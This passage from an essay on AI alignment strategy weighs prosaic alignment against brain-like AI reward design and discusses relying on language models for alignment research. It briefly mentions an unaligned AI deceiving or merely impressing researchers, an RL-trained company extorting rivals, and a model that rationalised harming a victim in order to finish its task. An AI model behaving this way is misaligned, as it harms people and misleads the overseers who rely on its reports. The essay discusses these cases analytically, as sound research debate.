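Another reason was that if AGI came soon, there would be less time to discover new principles, so AGI would more likely be prosaic. There would also be less time for alignment research, which would make each hour of it more valuable. Christiano guessed that an hour of work might matter ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later.

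He answered people who wanted to wait until they knew more about the design by arguing that, if four designs were equally likely, preparing for all of them would take at most four times as long as preparing for the right one. Byrnes could use the same argument, but it works only when the right design is among the candidates, and nobody can yet write down the cortex's algorithm.

Christiano expected prosaic AGI to learn by reinforcement. His example was an automated company trained to maximise profit, which is not much like a chatbot and might learn to influence governments or extort its rivals. He wrote that people had no way to make reinforcement learning carry out human wishes instead of optimising some easily calculated score. Byrnes says much the same about the empty slot for a reward function. So the classic argument for studying existing methods also supports studying reward design,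 at least if language models become mainly reward-driven.

Morgan S (2026), writing in *Prosaic AI alignment* on the tenth anniversary of Christiano's post of the same name, calls that post a foundational text. Morgan says it made the prosaic approach more or less the standard way of thinking in AI safety, "even if people forgot the original arguments". This is a judgement about the post's influence, which doesn't show that its idea was right.

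Another retrospective from 2026, *What just happened?* by Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, is more critical. Ngo thinks Christiano's prediction was right, because AGI has come much closer without anyone learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. But he thinks Christiano never found a defensible research strategy and was wrong to treat prosaic alignment and understanding intelligence as alternatives. According to Ngo, Christiano overlooked the possibility that engineers would build an AGI without understanding it and other researchers would then use a theory of intelligence to align it. Byrnes's ideas about reward might be useful to language model developers in this way, even if he is wrong about which AI comes first.

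### Leaving the research to language models

People may not need to solve alignment themselves. In *Why I support prosaic alignment*, Halberstadt (2026) says he thinks present methods only have to work until a descendant of today's language models can solve it, though people must be able to trust its answer after checking it. He doesn't expect present methods to keep a superintelligence safe. He says AI proved the Riemann hypothesis with only prosaic alignment and without doing too much harm.

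Some well-known people in the field are counting on something similar. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping it under human control, and hopes that AIs will find a solution while rapidly improving one another. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a backup plan in case the world doesn't agree on a pause. The leading companies would stop just short of superintelligence and spend their whole lead on alignment research, using the most advanced AIs they had. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, wants to use AI labour to make the next generation of AIs safe.

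If language models can do this research, they could do a lot of it quickly. Five people working for five years put in 25 years of work. A thousand copies of an equally good AI researcher could in principle do the same amount in nine days. It would take longer if each step had to wait for the one before, or for an agent to finish learning under a new reward function.

Byrnes's reply depends on which AI does the research. He thinks a brain-like AI that was not yet aligned wouldn't care whether its solution worked. At best it would try to impress people, who have often been impressed by wrong alignment ideas, and at worst it would try to deceive them. He also thinks it would arrive too late. By the time brain-like AIs could contribute to alignment, building superintelligence would take only a little more trial and error, while alignment would still need difficult conceptual work.

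He doesn't object to help from language models, but his 2025 view that they would remain only research tools is now the weakest part of his reply. Current models may well be able to read the literature on the hypothalamus, propose a circuit for sympathy and write a simulation of it.

His doubts about trust are harder to dismiss, and they also apply to language models. Nobody can formally prove that a system is kind, so people would have to judge many of the results by how convincing they were. Claude Mythos 5 produced bad arguments that its victim was not real, all of which favoured finishing its task. A model with the same habit could wrongly conclude that it had solved alignment, and then convince its supervisors.

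Halberstadt therefore thinks that theorists should now concentrate on asking the right questions and on breaking alignment into mathematical problems that language models could work on once they are strong enough. Drive research would still have value, but a person would have less reason to spend five years looking for the code for compassion, and more reason to work out what the code has to do and which experiment would show that it had failed. Halberstadt adds that future models may also be good at working those things out.

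### Whether the research could speed up the danger

Byrnes writes that he "desperately" hopes the people trying to work out the cortex's learning algorithm will keep failing, at least until there is a much better plan for making the result safe. He considers the search for a more powerful replacement for language models the most dangerous kind of AI research. He complains that nearly everyone he can think of who does this research describes it in terms that sound like safety, such as "controllability" and "robustness", though he believes most of them are sincere.

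His own work could have the same effect, because research on how the brain produces compassion is also research on how the brain works. He predicts that once people understand the cortex in outline, they will be able to fill in missing details from about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. Those would include papers on the drives.

Drive research could lose its benefit if it speeds up brain-like AI even slightly. Suppose the chance of disaster is 80% if brain-like AI comes first and 20% if language models do, and the research lowers the 80% to 78%. If p, the chance that brain-like AI comes first, is 0.1, the overall risk falls from 26% to 25.8%. But if the research also raises p to 0.11, the risk rises to about 26.4%. A rise in p of about a third of a percentage point would cancel the gain. If p started at 0.9, it would take a rise of about three points. These numbers are invented and leave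 out any benefit to language models, but they illustrate why people who think brain-like AI is unlikely to come first have the most reason to worry about speeding it up.

RLHF, which Christiano helped to invent, is a precedent. Ngo says alignment researchers at OpenAI turned it from a safety idea into a way of making language models useful. The company's raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used the same methods to train ChatGPT, whose launch brought many billions of dollars into AI. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good example conversations. Ngo finds this hard to believe and cites the raters' preferences. But OpenAI hadn't trained the original GPT-3 on example conversations, so the comparison can't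 show what such training would have achieved alone. Ngo also says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world.

Work on the Steering Subsystem seems less risky than work on the cortex's learning algorithm because, in Byrnes's account, intelligence comes from that algorithm and not from the drives. Someone with only the learning algorithm could build a capable and ruthless agent, so it is better to have the code for compassion first, even though it can't be used without the algorithm.

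The division isn't exact. Byrnes's theory of sympathy includes short-term predictors, which learn, and an account of how the cortex represents other people's feelings. Some drives would also make an AI more capable. Among the ways an AGI could surpass people, he lists stronger intellectual curiosity and more interest in getting things done than in status and gossip. A reward function that made brain-like agents pleasant to deal with could also help sell them, as RLHF helped sell chatbots.

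Marblestone's view that the brain's training signals are the main thing AI lacks raises a more serious problem. If he is right, the drives are a large part of what makes brains capable, so publishing research on them could speed up AI more than publishing a theory of the cortex would, and Byrnes's division between the two would offer no protection.

Researchers could still reduce the risk by choosing which drives to study. Rewards for practice help songbirds learn, and curiosity helps children learn, so the code for either drive might make an AI more capable. Compassion and the wish for approval are safer to study, if Byrnes is right that high-functioning sociopaths manage elaborate plans without caring about other people's welfare.

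Byrnes doesn't treat the matter as settled. In 2025 he wrote that practically everyone in AI safety thinks many others in the field are making things worse, and that they probably think the same of him. His December 2026 review opens with a joke that groups AI safety projects sure to do good with mythical animals.
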